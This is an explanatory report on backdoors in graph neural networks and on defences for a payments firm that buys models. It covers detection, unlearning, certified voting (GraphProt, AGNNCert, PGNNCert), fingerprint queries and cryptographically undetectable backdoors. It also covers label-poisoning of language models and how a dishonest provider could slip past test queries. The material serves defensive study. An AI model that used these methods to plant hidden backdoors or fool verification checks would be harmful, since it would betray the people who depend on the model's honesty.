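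Most of TRAP's apparent success on PubMed may have been ordinary error. In four of five other tests on that network, a model trained without any poisoned nodes still gave the attacker's label to 38–40% of the nodes with triggers. Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how DShield worked. The attack's success rate on PubMed was 32.6%, below the rate for an unpoisoned model. On Cora it was only 4.4%, but the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 points.

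A fraud team that uses only two labels would run into a problem that doesn't show up in these networks. To work out which label the attacker was aiming for, DShield gives each label a suspicion score and looks for outliers. It divides each score's distance from the median by the median of those distances. With two labels, both scores are always equally far from the median, so the test can't single out either label. For example, if the scores are 2 and 10, the median is 6, each score is 4 away, and the ratio is 1 for both. A payments firm could skip this step and assume that the target is "honest", because that is the label a thief wants.

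With 3,000 labelled accounts, DShield has to compare at most 9 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can manage. But the defender needs the whole training graph and has to train the final model itself, so DShield suits a firm that builds its own model from someone else's data. It can't help a customer whose provider keeps the training data, and it doesn't protect against GFM-BA, which leaves the training data unpoisoned.

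#### Unlearning: repairing a finished model

A buyer that has the model's parameters but not the training data can try backdoor unlearning. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GCleaner, which first tries to reconstruct the trigger. A backdoored model gives very similar internal representations to any graphs that contain the trigger, even if the graphs are otherwise very different. GCleaner therefore replaces the least important nodes in some clean graphs with an artificial pattern, and adjusts the pattern until the model's representations of these graphs are nearly alike.

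The method then makes two copies of the model. It fine-tunes one on the clean graphs, freezes it and uses it as a teacher. It trains the other to give the same output whether or not the pattern is present, and to agree with the teacher on clean graphs. Leaving out a term that compares which parts of the graph the model relies on, the quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert f(G') - f(G) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(G) - f_{\text{teacher}}(G) \rVert^2$$

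where *G* is a clean graph and *G′* is the same graph with the pattern added. The left-hand term weakens the backdoor, and the right-hand term preserves ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method against four attacks on four sets of graphs. The attacks succeeded 77–100% of the time before unlearning and always less than 7% afterwards. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 3 points. They gave the method 3% of the data as clean examples and ran it on a single consumer graphics card. Choosing where to put the artificial pattern was important. With random positions on one set of molecules, the attacks still succeeded 15–31% of the time after unlearning.

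One of the four datasets came from Bitcoin, but its results are weak evidence about fraud detection. Of its 1,174 graphs, 845 belong to one class, so a model that always chose that class would be right 72% of the time, while the models in the experiment were right 68–70% of the time before treatment. All four datasets also involve predictions about whole graphs, so a firm that scores single accounts would have to treat each account's neighbourhood as a separate graph.

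A buyer would also find it hard to confirm that the repair had worked. Zhang and colleagues knew the real triggers and could measure how often those triggers still worked. A payments firm could test only the pattern that GCleaner reconstructed, which might differ from the attacker's. The firm would also need to choose its clean examples carefully, because a random 3% of 3,000 accounts is only 90, which would often include no fraud.

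| Method | What the defender needs | Could a small buyer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based detection | The parameters, the records to check, and some trusted clean records for the threshold | Yes, with an engineer, but explaining every account separately is slow |
| Training on thinned graphs | The training graph, its labels and control of training | Only if it trains its own model |
| DShield | The training graph, its labels and control of training | Only if it trains its own model; the computing is modest |
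| GCleaner | The parameters and a small set of clean, labelled graphs | Yes, with an engineer and one consumer graphics card |

GCleaner is the most practical of these methods for a firm that downloads a model. A customer that pays for each prediction cannot use any of them without the provider's help.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these methods look for traces that known attacks happen to leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could avoid leaving such traces. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on loan applications it kept back, and the model does well. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their application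 so that the model approves it.

The company returns a model *h̃* to the bank and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application *x* into a very similar one, *x′*, for which the model gives the opposite answer. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish *h̃* from *h*, the model that honest training would have produced. An efficient program is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger, which rules out trying every possible key.

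With black-box undetectability, a buyer who can only send queries cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because a buyer who can examine the architecture, every parameter and the training data still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

#### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects a model file. In simplified form, with 1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse", the backdoored model is

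$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if the last digits of } x \text{ form a valid signature of the rest} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anyone who could find an input on which the backdoored model *h̃* and the original *h* differ would have forged a digital signature. The proof therefore assumes only that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. Online banking relies on the same assumption. The attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier without seeing its training data.

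Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help a defender much. Even someone who has collected many altered applications cannot use them to trigger the backdoor with a new one. If the payments firm caught one thief, it could block that thief's exact records but could not work out a rule for recognising the next thief.

A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, and the cents in a transfer can carry between 6 and 7 bits, so a thief would need about 77 transfers to hide one. The model would also have to read each amount separately. If the firm gave the model only the average amount, or rounded every amount to the nearest dollar, the signature would be lost. However, the provider could design the backdoor to use data other than the cents.

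#### Hiding a backdoor from a full inspection

The black-box guarantee doesn't apply to a buyer with the parameters, who might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For that buyer, Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction for a particular kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. In outline, it computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i a_i \cos(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)$$

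The training program picks the *w*'s and *b*'s at random and then learns the *a*'s from the data. A dishonest provider follows the program exactly, except that it draws the *w*'s from a distribution chosen so that, for a secret list of numbers *s*, every product *wᵢ · s* is close to π plus a whole-number multiple of 2π. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, adding *s* to an input reverses the sign of nearly every term and so reverses the answer.

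To anyone without *s*, the *w*'s look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the pattern would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also describe a similar backdoor for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights, but that proof rests on a different unproven assumption. If somebody found an efficient way to solve one of these problems, the corresponding proof would no longer hold.

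Since the provider cheats only in its choice of random numbers, a buyer can defend itself by choosing those numbers itself. It could send the provider a random seed with the order, hire someone else to repeat the training from the same seed, data and code, and compare the results. This would double the computing bill, but computing is a small part of the cost of an ordinary GNN. Small rounding differences between machines could prevent an exact match, so both trainers should use the same hardware and software. The buyer also has to trust the code. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the provider supplies expertise as well as computing, both of which a small firm usually needs.

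#### Backdoors that come only from poisoned labels

Many real attackers would have less control than the dishonest provider in these proofs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model to recognise the trigger. If that works, a defender with as many labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it too.

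Kaneko's experiments used language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but both did no better than chance when the secret was hard to learn.

The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, so it should extend to GNNs. But it excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret, and may not cover the tailored triggers that Xi and colleagues used. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. A payments firm might collect some after a series of thefts, but it will have none when deciding whether to accept the model.

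### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give methods that can do this even when the backdoor is undetectable, using only black-box access to the model. The guarantee depends on the true answers having a suitable mathematical structure, which the attacker can't change.

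Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random questions. A linear function is the easiest example. Suppose an account's true risk score is 2 points for each foreign transfer plus 3 for each transfer at night. An account with four foreign transfers and one at night should score 11, but it carries a trigger and the model gives it −9. The defender makes up a random account with five foreign transfers and two at night, which the model scores at 16. The defender then adds the two accounts to get one with nine foreign transfers and three at night, which the model scores at 27. Subtracting 16 from 27 gives 11, the correct score for the original account.

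The defender does not need to know what the trigger is, because its questions are random enough that they are unlikely to contain it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random questions, each pair of questions gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with 11 random accounts and taking the median result would then fail fewer than 3 times in 100 million.

Fraud is unlikely to have this structure. One foreign transfer at night may make an account suspicious, while an account with 50 may belong to a travel agency, so the risk doesn't add up across transfers. Adding two accounts together also has no obvious meaning when each has its own links. The defender would have to show that the true fraud labels are close to a function with the right structure, and a small firm has no practical way to do that.

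#### Do these results cover graph neural networks?

The black-box construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues works on any classifier, so in principle it covers a GNN. To use it on one, the attacker must be able to hide a signature in data that the model reads, and the altered input must still be a possible graph. Their white-box constructions cover models with random Fourier features and simple networks with random weights, but not GNNs. Whether a provider could hide a backdoor in a typical GNN from a buyer who has all its parameters is therefore still open.

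The removal method doesn't depend on the type of model, so it could be used on a GNN. But its guarantee would hold only if the true answers for the graphs had the required structure, and a firm has no reason to expect that of fraud labels. The impossibility result is therefore easier to apply to the payments firm than the removal method is, especially if the firm buys predictions and never holds the parameters.

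## Can a suspect model be used safely without seeing inside it?

A buyer can make a suspect model safer without seeing its parameters by running it on several pieces of each graph and taking a majority vote of the predictions. A piece that lacks most of the trigger is unlikely to activate the backdoor. In published tests, this approach removed most of the effect of known attacks, but its mathematical guarantees hold only within narrow limits.

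The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues listed black-box protection as an open need because detection methods then required access to training graphs and model parameters. One of its suggestions was to train a new model that is as accurate as the old one but lacks its backdoor. A buyer without the training data would have to train it on the old model's outputs, and providers try to prevent this kind of copying. Voting avoids this problem because it keeps the original model.

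The main voting method for backdoored graph models is GraphProt. Yang and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for a second company to run for a business. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the method, describes it without the second company and adds a guarantee.

### How GraphProt votes

GraphProt starts by removing nodes that look out of place. It splits the nodes into two clusters by their links and, separately, into two clusters by their data. It treats the smaller cluster in each split as suspicious and removes the nodes that are in both smaller clusters. Suppose a merchant's graph has 20 accounts. If the smaller cluster has five accounts in the split by links and four in the split by data, and three accounts are in both, GraphProt removes those three and keeps the other 17.

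An honest graph also has a smaller cluster, so the filter can remove honest nodes. Even if the two splits were unrelated, a cluster of five and a cluster of four from the same 20 accounts would share one account on average.

GraphProt then takes *K* samples of the remaining nodes in one of three ways. Random sampling picks a fixed share of the nodes and keeps the links between them. Topology sampling groups closely linked nodes into clusters and draws one node from each, which spreads the sample across the graph. Topology-feature sampling does the same and also sets some of the nodes' attributes to zero. GraphProt queries the model on each sample and returns the most common label. It breaks ties by the order of the labels. A firm with two labels can avoid ties by using an odd number of samples.

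The samples can be very small. In AIDS, a benchmark collection of molecules, the average graph has about 16 atoms, so a 20% sample has three. If five of the 16 atoms form a trigger, about 71% of random samples contain at least one trigger atom, but only 2% contain three. GraphProt therefore depends on small fragments of the trigger not activating the backdoor.

Sampling 20% of the nodes also removes about 96% of the links, because a link survives only if both of its nodes do. A model that still does well on such samples must be working mostly from the nodes' own data. That may be fine for molecules, but a payments firm usually buys a graph model because the links matter.

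### Results against known attacks

Yang and colleagues tested GraphProt on three common types of GNN (GCN, SAGE and GAT), which differ in how they combine neighbours' data. Five of the six datasets they used describe molecules or proteins, and the sixth, COLLAB, describes groups of scientific collaborators. They trained the backdoored model on two thirds of each dataset and used the rest for testing.

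In the main comparison, the attacker used Xi and colleagues' tailored triggers, each with five nodes. GraphProt took five samples per graph at a rate of 20%, and topology-feature sampling kept 80% of the attributes. The table shows the results for topology sampling on a GCN.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GraphProt | Attack success, model without a backdoor | Accuracy drop with GraphProt (points) |
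|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.8% | 14.2% | 16.5% | 1.9 |
| ENZYMES | 97.1% | 14.3% | 20.4% | 2.8 |
| DHFR | 100% | 17.6% | 15.3% | 2.9 |
| NCI1 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| PROTEINS | 74.4% | 11.2% | 21.4% | 3.6 |
| COLLAB | 94.4% | 17.4% | 10.3% | 5.1 |

The model without a backdoor shows how much of the remaining attack success is ordinary error. On AIDS, this clean model gave the attacker's label to 16.5% of triggered graphs, partly because tailored triggers also exploit weaknesses in clean models. GraphProt's rate was slightly lower, at 14.2%. The 1.9-point accuracy drop on AIDS is also measured against the clean model, and the backdoor itself accounts for 0.7 points of it.

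Across three GNN types and six datasets, attack success under topology sampling averages 16.1%, almost the same as the 16.2% for models without a backdoor. These averages are calculated from the individual results because the paper's summary figures do not quite match them. With GNNSecurer, a detector that needs access to the model's internals, attack success averages 21.2%. Accuracy also drops more with GNNSecurer, by an average of 5.9 points compared with 3.5 for topology sampling.

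GraphProt gave less complete protection against two other attacks, which Yang and colleagues tried only on the GCN. Topology sampling lowered the average success rate of the fixed-subgraph attack from 72.5% to 11.9%, and that of an attack built from motifs (small recurring patterns of links) from 89.8% to 15.0%. Clean models gave the attacker's label only 6.1% and 8.2% of the time, respectively. Some of the difference between the defended and clean models may come from mistakes the model makes on tiny samples, whether or not it has a backdoor. Running GraphProt on a clean model would settle this, but the published results include no such test.

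The best sampling method varied. On AIDS with a GCN, topology-feature sampling lowered attack success to 5.8%, but accuracy fell more, by 4.9 points. On PROTEINS, attack success was 19.7% with topology-feature sampling and 11.2% with topology sampling. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which method works best on its own model. Differences of a few points may also be noise. The 2024 preprint reported 16.2% for the AIDS test, while the later paper reported 14.2%. For random sampling on ENZYMES, the figures were 22.8% and 27.1%.

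In further tests on the AIDS dataset, the trigger's shape made little difference, but attack success rose sharply once the trigger reached about eight nodes, half of an average molecule. A majority vote gives little protection when the trigger makes up most of the graph. Taking more samples improved both protection and accuracy, but the benefit levelled off by 22 samples.

A firm that copies the method should set the sample size separately from the number of samples. The formula for topology sampling sets the number of clusters to the number of nodes divided by *K*, rounded down. With 16 nodes and 22 samples, this formula produces empty samples, so Yang and colleagues presumably used a different rule in this test.

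An attacker who expected the vote could also design the backdoor to respond to any single trigger node instead of the whole pattern. In the 16-atom example, 71% of samples would then activate it, and the attacker would win at least three of the five votes about 84% of the time, unless the filter removed some of the trigger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the defense can resist such adaptive attacks, so they added a guarantee.

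### What the guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. For GraphProt, the limit is the number of nodes in the trigger.

Let *n* be the number of nodes in the graph and *s* the number in each sample. Suppose the attacker alters *r* existing nodes, and GraphProt draws its samples at random, allowing repeats. The share of possible samples that contain no altered node is

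$$q = \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s$$

The model's votes on those samples stay the same. The attacker might change all the others, which are a share 1 − *q* of the total. In the worst case, every one of them moves from the leading label A to the runner-up B, so each changed vote narrows the lead by two. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two labels' shares of the vote before the attack, A is certain to stay ahead when

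$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-q)$$

leaving out a small correction for rounding. With 16 nodes, samples of three and one altered node, *q* is (15/16)³ = 0.82. The lead must therefore exceed 0.35, which for two labels means a vote of about 68% to 32%.

If the attacker adds *r* nodes without changing the existing ones, all the original samples are still possible, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The lead must then exceed ((*n* + *r*)/*n*)*ˢ* − 1, which is a little easier to achieve.

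| Nodes in the trigger | Lead needed if the attacker alters nodes | Lead needed if the attacker adds nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Impossible | 0.95 |
| 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

A lead can't exceed 1, so in a molecule of this size even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee against a five-node trigger, the size Yang and colleagues used in their main tests. GraphProt stopped most of those attacks in practice because a fragment of the trigger wasn't enough to activate the backdoors, but the guarantee has to hold even when a single trigger node is enough.

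If the sampling rate stays at 20%, a larger graph does not raise the number of altered nodes the guarantee covers, because the samples grow with the graph. With 1,000 nodes and samples of 200, the guarantee still covers at most three altered nodes. Samples of ten nodes would raise the limit to 66, but the model would then see only 1% of the accounts and about one link in 11,000 in each sample.

#### A probable misprint

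Yang, Lai and colleagues, in *GraphProt*, print a weaker condition for altered nodes. In the copy that the conference gave to attendees, it amounts to

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2q$$

which lowers the required lead by exactly 1. For one altered node in the 16-node example, the required lead would be −0.65, so the condition would certify every prediction, including one with a tied vote. That can't be right, because the altered node appears in 18% of samples and could easily break a tie. Their separate condition for added nodes gives the stricter version derived above when the size of the graph stays the same. Anyone who implements the method should check the final paper and its separate proof before relying on a certificate for altered nodes.

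#### Gaps between the proof and the method

The proof covers only random sampling. Topology sampling did better in most of the tests, but the proof does not cover it because changing a few links can redraw the clusters and so change every sample. The proof also assumes that samples come from the whole graph, but GraphProt filters the graph first, and a trigger could affect which nodes the filter removes. A firm that wants the guarantee has to use random sampling and switch off the filter. It also has to fix the number of nodes per sample in advance, because if each sample is always 20% of the nodes, an attacker who adds nodes can also enlarge the samples.

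The firm must also estimate the vote shares from a limited number of queries. With five unanimous votes, it can be 95% confident only that the leading label has at least 55% of all possible votes. If there are two labels, that is a lead of 0.10, which is too small to certify the label against even one altered node. Eight unanimous votes would be enough for one altered node, and 81 for three. If the graph is very small, the firm can instead query every possible sample and calculate the exact shares. A graph with 16 nodes has at most 816 different samples of three nodes.

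Yang and colleagues took 1,000 samples per graph to measure certified accuracy, the share of test graphs for which the answer was both correct and provably safe. The best sampling rate was about 20%, which gave a certified accuracy of 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1. Certified accuracy fell towards zero as the rate approached 60%. These figures are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not give the trigger size in their discussion. They also report accuracies of 56.4% and 40.3% on triggered graphs, but they counted only graphs that met the condition for altered nodes, so these figures may depend on the misprint.

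A firm could use certificates to decide which answers to trust, accepting certified "honest" answers automatically and sending everything else to a person. If its certified accuracy matched the figure for the AIDS dataset, a person might have to review up to 64% of cases, which is too many for most fraud teams.

Within its limits, the guarantee holds for any backdoor, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker built it. This includes the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, provided the thief changes few enough nodes. The only requirement on the model is that it always gives the same answer to the same input. A dishonest service could violate this by recognising several samples as pieces of one graph and answering them together.

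### Limiting each change to one vote

GraphProt's random samples overlap, so one altered node can affect many votes. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee by dividing the graph into fixed pieces. A hash function assigns each account to one of *T* pieces. Each piece contains every account, but only the outgoing links of the accounts assigned to it. A two-way link becomes two one-way links, which may go to different pieces. A GNN passes data along links, so an account can influence others in only one piece. A thief who adds an account can therefore change at most one vote, however many links the new account has.

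Suppose the firm uses 30 pieces, and the model's vote on an account is 22 for "fraud" and 8 for "honest". Six new accounts can change at most six votes, which leaves 16 to 14, so the answer is still "fraud". The pieces are fixed, so there is no sampling error and the guarantee is certain within its assumptions. At a 20% rate, GraphProt's guarantee covers up to about three nodes, while 30 pieces can withstand up to 14 changes if the vote is unanimous.

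Li and Wang also tested a version that assigns links, rather than accounts, to pieces. Each changed link then affects at most one vote, but a new account with 50 links could change 50 votes. Since a thief can make many small transfers cheaply, the version that assigns accounts would be safer for a payments firm.

In their tests, certified accuracy was about 70% for single nodes against 200 changes, and about 60% for whole graphs against 10 changes. Withstanding 200 changes takes at least 400 pieces, and so at least 400 queries. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, using 80 pieces lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised prediction time from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

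AGNNCert can judge accounts one at a time, which GraphProt can't do without changes. But AGNNCert's guarantee doesn't cover changes to the data of the account being judged, which matters for fraud. The proof shows that in most of the pieces, an altered account cannot influence other accounts. An account's own data appear in every piece, so a thief who alters them could change every vote on that account. The guarantee covers a trigger made of surrounding accounts, but not one hidden in the thief's own transfer amounts if the firm stores those as data on the account.

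A similar problem affects GraphProt. Many of the figures a payments firm keeps for an account, such as transfers per day, depend on the account's links. If a new account sends money to ten existing ones, their figures change too, so 11 accounts count as changed in the proof instead of one. To keep the guarantee meaningful, the firm would have to recalculate these figures within each piece or leave them out.

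The guarantee applies to any GNN, whoever trained it, so in principle a customer who only buys predictions could use it. But Li and Wang found that training their models on pieces as well as whole graphs raised certified accuracy, especially on large datasets. A bought model may never have been trained on graphs with 29 out of every 30 links missing. If its predictions on such pieces are little better than guesses, the votes will be close and the guarantee will cover few changes or none.

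Li and Wang designed the method for clean models and did not test it on backdoored ones. Adding a trigger is a change to the graph like any other, so the proof still holds for a backdoored model. But they warn that a backdoor could narrow the gap between the labels, which would weaken the guarantee.

#### When the firm controls the training

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which uses the same kind of division to protect against poisoned training data. PGNNCert cuts every training graph into *S* pieces and trains *S* models, each on one piece from every graph. It divides a new graph the same way, and each model votes on its own piece. When it divides graphs by node, a poisoned node can affect only one model and a poisoned link at most two.

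On PROTEINS, the version that assigns links to pieces had a certified accuracy of 74.4% with no poisoned links, 51.8% with five, 26.0% with ten and zero with 15. By default, Li and colleagues trained 50 models for predictions about nodes and 60 for predictions about whole graphs. Training that many small GNNs is practical, and they can train in parallel, but training that many large models would take a lot of compute.

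PGNNCert works only if the defender controls the training. It would suit a firm that builds its own model from data it doesn't fully trust, but it can't repair a model that someone else has already trained. Its proof assumes that the attacker changes only the training data, whereas a backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the graph after training. The same counting argument should cover both changes, because a vote can change only if its model or its piece changes, so *p* altered models and *r* altered pieces can change at most *p* + *r* votes. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

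| | GraphProt | AGNNCert | PGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack it addresses | Triggers in the graph at prediction time | Any change to the graph at prediction time | Poisoned training data |
| Predictions | Whole graphs | Nodes and whole graphs | Nodes and whole graphs |
| Control of training | Not needed | Not needed for the proof, but used in the tests | Needed |
| Work per prediction | 5 queries, or about 1,000 for a certificate | One query per piece | One query to each of 50 or 60 models |
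| Tested on backdoored models | Yes | No | No |

### Using a vote in a payments firm

Extra queries can cost more than the original service. Five samples per account would raise the payments firm's yearly bill for daily scoring from 18,250 dollars to 91,250, and 1,000 samples would raise it to about 18 million. AGNNCert with 30 pieces would cost about 550,000 dollars a year if the provider charged for each account in each piece. The firm could limit the cost by using the vote only for its most important decisions. Certifying ten large payouts a day with 1,000 samples each would cost 36,500 dollars a year.

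GraphProt works only on whole graphs, which may be less of a problem for other buyers. Wen and colleagues call whole-graph classification the dominant use of GNNs sold as a service. But the relational models from Stanford and Kumo are mainly for questions about individual records. If the firm used GraphProt on one account's neighbourhood, ordinary sampling at 20% would leave out the account in four of every five samples. The firm could keep the account in every sample, but then any trigger in the account's own data would be in every sample too.

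The provider's protection against theft could also interfere with the vote. GraphRP, the defence that Wen and colleagues propose, distorts a model's answers when incoming graphs look unusual. GraphProt's queries look unusual because they are tiny fragments with few links, and sending several for every real graph resembles an attempt to copy the model. Before relying on the votes, a firm should check that its contract allows such queries, tell the provider what it plans to do, and compare the votes with known cases.

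Another weakness is that the samples are random, so a thief whose graph fails once might succeed by trying the same graph again. The firm can prevent this by using a secret key to choose the samples, so that an identical graph always gets the same ones. A thief could still change the graph slightly and try again, so the firm should also limit the number of attempts.

GraphProt needs no training data and only ordinary queries to the model, so a firm with one capable programmer could run it in-house. The defence provider in Yang and colleagues' 2024 proposal would do this work for the firm, but it would mainly be selling staff time.

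Hiring a defence provider also means trusting a second outsider. The provider would see every customer's records and every answer, which is enough to start copying the model. A thief could also bribe a dishonest employee there to skip the vote, and would then not need a backdoor. The firm can limit this risk by asking for the samples and individual votes behind each answer. It could then repeat a few randomly chosen queries itself and check that the model gives the same votes.

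## Can a client check which model the service runs, and keep its data hidden?

A client can catch many changes to a hosted model with about ten well-chosen test queries, and cryptography can hide the client's graph from the companies that process it. Neither protection provides the other, because a service could run the agreed model and still read every transfer, or keep the transfers secret but run a cheaper model. It could also run the agreed model but return a different answer from the model's.

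File signatures don't let a client check which model the service runs, because a client that buys predictions never holds the model file. If the service reports the file's hash, the client still has to trust that the service used that file to produce the answers.

### Test queries with known answers

In *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) check a model through the same interface that ordinary customers use. Their method is meant for a firm that trains a GNN, uploads it to a cloud service and worries that someone will alter it there. An intruder with access to the cloud storage could flip a few bits in the parameters or replace the whole file.

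Before the model goes live, the verifier picks "fingerprint nodes", whose labels would probably change if somebody altered the model, and records their labels. Later the verifier queries the service about the same nodes. A single mismatch with the recorded labels shows that something has changed.

Suppose a fraud model labels an account as fraudulent when its score is above 0.5. It gives one account 0.98 and another 0.52. A change to the parameters that lowers both scores by 0.05 flips only the second account's label, so the second account is the better fingerprint. A verifier who can see scores but not parameters can rank nodes by 1 minus the model's confidence in its own label, which is 0.02 for the first account and 0.48 for the second. A verifier with the parameters can measure sensitivity more directly:

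$$\Phi_i = \sum_j \left| \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta_j} \right|$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the distance between the model's scores for node *i* and the node's label, and the θ's are the parameters. The prediction for a node with a high total depends strongly on the exact values of many parameters.

An older method for image models picks inputs that together activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. Wu and colleagues found that it worked poorly on GNNs, which often have only two layers. Two or three nodes already activate most of the neurons, so the method has little basis for choosing others.

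If tampering changes each answer independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* fingerprint nodes reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.3, querying five nodes detects the tampering 83% of the time, and querying ten detects it 97% of the time. At 1 cent a query, a ten-node check costs 10 cents, or $36.50 a year for a payments firm that runs it daily. If the service returns exact scores as well as labels, one query may be enough, because almost any change to the parameters changes the scores slightly.

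### What the verifier has to know

The method has four versions. In the two "transductive" versions, the service holds one fixed graph and a query contains only a node's ID. In the two "inductive" versions, the client sends a graph with each query. Each kind has one version for a verifier with full knowledge of the model (F) and one for a verifier with limited knowledge (L), such as the scores the model's owner agrees to share.

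| Version | Knowledge of the model | Graph | Detection with one query: mean (range) | Time to prepare one node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive-F | All parameters | The service's fixed graph | 66% (18–100%) | 4–78 seconds |
| Transductive-L | Scores | The service's fixed graph | 68% (12–100%) | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Inductive-F | All parameters | The verifier's own | 81% (18–100%) | 23–733 seconds |
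| Inductive-L | Scores | The verifier's own | 81% (22–100%) | About 34 seconds |

Each mean covers 20 results, from five kinds of tampering on three citation networks and a network of political blogs. The times are for an ordinary processor. Knowing the parameters made almost no difference on average, which is good for customers. However, Wu and colleagues consider the full-knowledge version more stable on a fixed graph.

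The inductive versions probably do better because the verifier can edit the graph. It changes the fingerprint nodes' data and links so that the nodes move closer to the point where their labels would flip, and skips any edit that would flip a label straight away.

Even randomly chosen nodes did fairly well, with a mean detection rate of 51% on a fixed graph and 57% on a graph supplied by the verifier. When an attacker substituted a poisoned model for the one trained on PubMed, the network of medical papers, a single random node exposed the change 99.8% of the time because the damage was so widespread. Careful selection helped most when the damage was subtle. On Cora, a smaller citation network, flipping one bit of a random parameter changed a random node's answer 3.1% of the time and a fingerprint node's answer 71.1% of the time.

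The formula overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that query results are independent. If they were independent for the bit flips on Cora, fingerprint nodes would need about 39 times fewer queries than random ones to reach the same detection rate. In the tests, they needed only 2.7 times fewer when both methods reached complete detection. One likely reason is that the fingerprint nodes tend to miss the same alterations. Across all the tests, the reduction ranged from none to sevenfold. Wu and colleagues report that most detections needed fewer than ten nodes, so ten is a sensible starting number, but a firm shouldn't count on a 97% chance of detection. The hardest case was a model trained on a maliciously rewired version of the blog network, where one query detected the change only 12–22% of the time. At 12%, reaching 97% would take 28 queries even if the results were independent.

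The payments firm sends its own graph to the service, so it would need the Inductive-L version. It would have to build the tests on a small, fixed graph, because new transfers would change the answers on its live ledger. It also needs trustworthy first answers, which an auditor can supply if it holds the agreed model. If only the provider holds the model, the firm can record the service's answers on the first day and detect later changes, but it can't tell whether the first day's model was the one in the contract.

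Fingerprint nodes may also raise false alarms because their scores lie close to the cut-off. If the service moves to a different kind of chip, rounding differences alone could flip a label.

### If the provider recognises the test

A dishonest provider that recognised the test queries could send them to the original model and send everything else to another one. Wu and colleagues make the tests harder to predict by drawing a random group of candidates first and choosing the most sensitive nodes from that group. If the graph has *N* nodes, the attacker answers honestly about *m* of them, and the verifier tests *k*, the chance that the attacker covers every test is about

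$$\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

With 5,000 accounts and ten tests, an attacker who answers honestly for half the accounts escapes detection 0.1% of the time. One who answers honestly for 4,500 escapes 35% of the time. When the verifier supplies the graph, it randomly chooses the label towards which it pushes each fingerprint node.

A thief may need only one account to pass, and an attacker who lies about just one of the 5,000 accounts escapes ten tests 99.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker who answers nearly all queries honestly gains nothing, but that is true only of attackers with other aims, such as a saboteur who wants to ruin the model or a provider that wants to save money by running a cheaper one.

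A backdoor that responds only to a trigger would also escape detection. A provider could wrap the original model in the signature-checking rule that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe, and every fingerprint node would still receive the right label. The bit-flip results count only attacks that reduce the model's accuracy by more than 5%, so they provide little evidence about changes that barely affect accuracy, like this one. Wu and colleagues also leave out tampering during training because, they argue, the owner can easily download and validate the finished model, but the work on undetectable backdoors shows that no such validation can be complete.

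A firm can at least avoid making its tests obvious. If it sends the same frozen graph every morning, the provider will soon notice. It could instead send ten new fingerprint nodes a day from its usual account, mixed in with its usual queries. Preparing a year's supply would take about 35 hours on an ordinary computer.

### Proving that the service computed correctly

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a client that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes every parameter without disclosing any of them. It then sends, with each answer, a proof that this model produced the answer from the client's input.

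It may seem odd that a client could check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and there is a quick random test for that. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

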